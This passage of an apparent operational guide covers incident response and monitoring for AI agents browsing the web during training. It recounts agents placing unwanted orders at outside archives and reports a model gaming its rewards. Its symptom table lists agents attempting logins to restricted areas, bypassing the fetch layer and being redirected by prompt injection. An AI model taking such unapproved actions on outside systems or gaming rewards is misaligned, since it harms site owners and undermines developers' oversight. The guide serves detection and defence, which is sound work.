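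3. She then searches for similar addresses elsewhere and finds 45 orders at two other archives. Neither has complained. Silence from a site isn't a sign that all is well, because the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

4. Before noon a person writes to all three owners. The message explains what happened and confirms that it has stopped, lists the orders so that staff can cancel them, and offers to pay for lost time. The agent doesn't go back to cancel anything, because that would mean more automated changes to the same systems. AISI similarly worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

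5. The engineer reads the rollouts to find the cause. The question was about the contents of letters that nobody had scanned, so no page could answer it, and the agent had tried every link. She removes the question from the pool and adds the link's pattern to the blocked addresses.

6. The developer checks whether any of the 16 rollouts earned a reward. If so, training may have strengthened the habit, and the safest correction is to return to the version of the model saved before the first of the two steps. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards.

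7. The team repeats the task against a copy of the catalogue with the new rule in place, and only then resumes the live stage.

Prompt notice matters because system owners can't repair damage they don't know about. Anthropic notified the affected organisations four days after it began its review. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google's case wasn't made public for months, though that doesn't show when the affected companies learned of it.

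### Figures to watch

Verma recommends tracking how often an agent violates a rule, gets stuck in a loop or hands a task to a person, and how often it can undo its own actions. An operator can add these figures, with suggested targets, for effects on outside systems.

| Figure | Target |
|---|---|
| Outgoing connections that don't pass through the fetch layer | None |
| Requests that the log ties to a task and a subagent | 100% |
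| Requests that submit or change something, in a read-only stage | None, apart from approved searches |
| Refused requests per task | Steady, with no rise during training |
| New destinations per task | Similar to earlier tasks of the same kind |
| Time from an alarm to the last outgoing request | Under a minute |
| Time from a complaint to the responsible rollout | Under an hour |

A change in one of these figures can have several causes. The table gives the likeliest ones and the first thing to check.

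| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall records traffic that is missing from the fetch layer's log | A code environment has its own route to the internet | The network settings of every machine in the run |
| Requests continue after a stop | Retries are still in the queue, or the orchestrator is restarting subagents | The queue and the order of the shutdown |
| One task opens hundreds of similar addresses | The question has no findable answer, or the agent is stuck in a loop | Whether the agent can report failure without penalty |
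| Refused submissions rise during training | The reward favours finishing a form over finding the answer | High-scoring rollouts with refused requests |
| Several subagents suddenly visit the same unfamiliar site | A prompt injection, or a poor instruction from the orchestrator | The last page that each subagent read |
| Failed logins appear in a read-only task | The agent is trying to enter a restricted area | Stop the task, then read the rollout |
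| A site complains, but the log has no matching request | The clocks differ, the log has a gap, or another program is using the agent's name | The network address and signature in the site's own records |
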